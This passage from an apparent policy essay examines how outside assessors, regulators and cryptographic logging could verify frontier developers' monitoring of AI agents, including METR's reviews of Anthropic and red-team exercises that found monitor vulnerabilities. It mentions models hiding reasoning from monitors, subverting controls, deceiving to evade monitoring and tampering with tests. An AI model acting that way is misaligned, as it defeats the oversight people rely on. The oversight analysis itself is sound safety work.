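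| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | Six people for four months, with limited access to training, evaluations and internal use | Public reports and an explanation of their working conditions | Confidential information |
| Government testing | Models before release, under voluntary agreements | Selected findings and trends | Depends on the agreement |
| Frontier Model Forum | No inspection | Shared recommendations | Everything that members don't choose to publish |

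The METR pilot is the most useful for comparing rivals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all assessed over the same month. For a developer deciding whether to trust its competitors, a common assessor is more useful than four separate reports by different ones. METR could also tell readers whether redactions mattered. Except where its report notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing else important to its conclusions.

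But a one-month assessment soon goes out of date. Embedded assessors, who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff, could follow changes as they happen. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checking only the finished model is too late, because some of the most serious risks arise when a company uses the model internally before release. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, including whether monitors cover every deployment, and assessors can't learn about those by testing the model alone.

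Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the closest to this idea. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices. It also quotes Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's project is the most relevant to monitorability. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will investigate whether models try to subvert their alignment or the controls on them, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

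*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, describes the terms of the assessment in unusual detail. They include access to many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, safety documents and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI provides computers and workspace but doesn't pay Transluce. It also approves individual Transluce staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

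The ban on publishing results about internal-only models seriously limits what outsiders can learn. If the newest internal model hid its reasoning from monitors, Transluce could tell OpenAI and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the complete report, but it couldn't tell the public. Rivals and regulators reading the public report would learn only about models OpenAI had already released. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management and may act on what it reads, but it can't give other developers the assurance they need.

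Critics also say OpenAI has fallen short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement doesn't meet the pledge. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It plans a broader assessment in early 2027, but the details aren't final.

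Government testers can see models before release too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its British counterpart, UK AISI. Governments are used to handling secrets, and UK AISI has shown that they can publish a trend across several developers without identifying every model. But a developer can decline a voluntary agreement or limit what it covers, and testing a model before release doesn't show whether the developer's own monitors are running.

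The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has so far mainly contributed shared norms. In January 2026, its issue brief on chain-of-thought monitorability recommended that developers publish results from standard monitorability tests, avoid training models to make their reasoning look nice, and prefer designs that need written reasoning until other methods give similar insight. The brief did not recommend publishing the reasoning itself, for much the same reason OpenAI gave for hiding o1-preview's reasoning.

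But the brief qualifies two of these norms with "all else equal" and gives members no way to check one another. A developer could follow it and still have no evidence that its rivals had done the same. The Forum could provide some of that evidence by having one assessor test all its members and share the results with them.

### Who controls the report

Giving an outside assessor access is of limited use to the public if the developer controls what the assessor publishes. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control, citing trade secrets. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors also ask for time to fix problems before publication.

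It can be sensible to delay publishing a flaw for a short time. If an assessor finds that a monitor misses commands hidden in image files, publishing this immediately would tell attackers how to exploit it. But without a deadline, the delay could last until the developer has replaced the model, when the finding matters much less. A fixed limit, such as 60 days, with a public notice that a finding exists, would protect the monitor without hiding the problem indefinitely.

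Letting developers veto a review is worse than letting them redact it, because readers can't see that anything is missing. Suppose assessors write ten reviews, five favourable and five critical, and developers block four of the critical ones. The public then sees five favourable reviews and one critical one. A redaction at least leaves a visible gap, and assessors can, if permitted, say whether the missing material affected their conclusion.

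Independence is a separate question. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A financial auditor with comparable ties might have to step aside.

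Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it can't force Anthropic to fix anything. METR's independence is harder to judge, but its published work doesn't suggest that it is protecting the company.

### What private access revealed about Anthropic's monitoring

The clearest example is METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a public appendix on internal monitoring that covers automated checks after the event, tests of those checks, measures that block actions, and the limitations of the whole system. METR received the internal version.

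In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

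This changes how to interpret Anthropic's conclusion, because effective monitors might also keep a more capable model safe, but reassurance based on models being unable to do much harm ends once they can. METR also wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, so it is uncertain how long even the favourable part of its review will hold.

A customer who reads the review can trust Anthropic's public account a little less, but can't tell how much weaker the monitoring was or estimate a catch rate. The assessment was also fairly light, because the three reviewers relied solely on the internal report and didn't have the access that Anthropic later gave METR's embedded staff. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but the published version has no redactions. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and didn't alter any conclusions. Allowing such a critical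 review is modestly good evidence of Anthropic's openness, though it doesn't show what the company would do with a more damaging one.

An outsider can learn more by attacking a monitor than by reading about it. In March, someone from METR spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published results from a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a Redwood Research employee, which also found several new ones. Two people finding new vulnerabilities within weeks suggests that developers can't rely on their own testing to find them all. The exercises don't show how often a model would find the same vulnerabilities, because the testers were skilled and trying hard.

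METR's next review shows a drawback of deeper access. For a November assessment of how much AI was accelerating its research, Anthropic shared extensive private data as well as its internal report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, while METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing information. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own warning threshold. As Brinsa complains, the public got METR's conclusions without the evidence. Readers knew more than before, but they had to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

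### What the law requires

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI have to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models, by the time a model reaches the market. According to TNW, the report must cover evaluations, safety measures and any reports from external evaluators. Because the report goes to a regulator, it can contain details that the developer wouldn't publish. OpenAI has signed the whole code.

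Each report must also include five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. These can expose a badly designed test, but they are too few to verify a catch rate. If a monitor missed 10% of bad sessions, five random bad sessions would include a miss only 41% of the time. The samples may also leave out the reasoning the monitor relied on.

TNW may be too generous in presenting the code as turning the 2025 position paper's request for monitorability results into an official filing. A developer that relies on reading the chain of thought as a safety measure would presumably have to describe that measure, but a general duty to report evaluations doesn't specifically require a monitorability score.

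US state laws concentrate on incidents. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, comes closest to covering monitoring. The incidents developers must report include a model using deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risk. The law doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require a monitorability score.

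An incident can be reported only if somebody notices it, so a developer whose monitor misses every attempt to evade it would have nothing to report, while one with a better monitor might have to report several. Lawmakers could correct for this by requiring developers to also report how much their monitors cover and the results of staged tests.

### Proving that a monitor ran

A developer could also give outsiders technical evidence that its monitor ran, without showing them the transcripts. The simplest method uses a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the code, and in practice nobody can reconstruct a long transcript from its hash.

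After each session with the billing agent, the developer's software could record the hash of the transcript, the version of the monitor, its score and the time. At the end of each day, the developer would publish one hash of the whole log. If it later added a missing check or changed a score, the log would no longer match the published hash. An assessor on the developer's premises could pick sessions at random and check that the transcripts match the log. If 1% of the sessions had no valid record, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

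This works only if the assessor has a complete list of sessions. A developer could leave an experiment off the list, deliberately or because nobody had connected it to the logging system. The assessor would have to compare the list with independent evidence, such as records of the models' computing time. A large amount of unexplained computing time would be a reason to look further.

A matching log also doesn't prove that the monitor produced the recorded scores. Some processors can help by signing a statement of which program they ran, which is called remote attestation. Without reading a particular transcript, an outsider could check that an approved version of the monitor had processed it, but would have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's security.

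A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip. It proves mathematically that a particular program produced a particular result, without revealing the program's private data. But producing such a proof for a large language model has taken far more computation than running the model, so it is a poor fit for a monitor that has to read millions of long sessions. A linear probe needs far less computation, but the developer would also have to prove that the activations the probe read came from the agent, which means proving the computation of the much larger network that produced them.

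Developers could start publishing hashes of their logs using existing software. Attestation would take more work, because it would have to cover every system on which the agents run, and zero-knowledge proofs of whole monitoring systems are much further off. None of these methods shows that a monitor detects unwanted behaviour. An assessor would still have to run the monitor on sessions in which the billing agent tampered with a test and count how many it flagged.
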